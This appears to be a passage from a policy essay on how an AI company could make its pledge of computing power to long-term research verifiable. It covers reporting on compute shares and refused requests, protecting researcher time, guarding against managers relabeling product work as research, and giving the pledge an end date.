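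The company can publish shares of its total computing without revealing how many chips it has. The report should include refused requests, because a team can get its full share in a form it can't use, such as overnight time on old chips. The head of the team should also sign a short statement on whether the computing arrived when the team needed it.

The computing pledge should also set a minimum number of long-term researchers and require the company to count the months they spend on other work. If a company kept its 8% promise but lent half of these researchers to product launches, much of the computing power would sit idle or go to badly planned experiments.

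The most likely way to cheat is to relabel work. A manager short of chips for a launch can describe a release test as research on future oversight, much as defense managers could keep a basic research budget intact while filling it with applied projects. Outside reviewers could read a sample of projects each year, but JASON's members disagreed widely when they tried to judge defense grants by their titles. Reviewers would do better if they had enough detail about each project to answer a specific question, such as whether the company would need the result for either of its next two releases.

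Ring-fenced money can also protect weak research, because a team that knows its budget is safe may keep an unpromising project going for years. The company can reduce this problem by protecting the total rather than each project. Independent reviewers could assess the projects every year and close bad ones, and the computing power would go to other long-term research instead of the next launch. This doesn't help if none of the available long-term research is worth the money, so the pledge needs an end date, when the board can compare the whole program with other uses of the chips. Anyone who needs those chips for a release shouldn't make the comparison.

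A large promise is also harder to keep in a bad quarter. A long-term team will often do better with 5% that executives can't take back than with 20% that they can, because it can then plan experiments that take more than one quarter.
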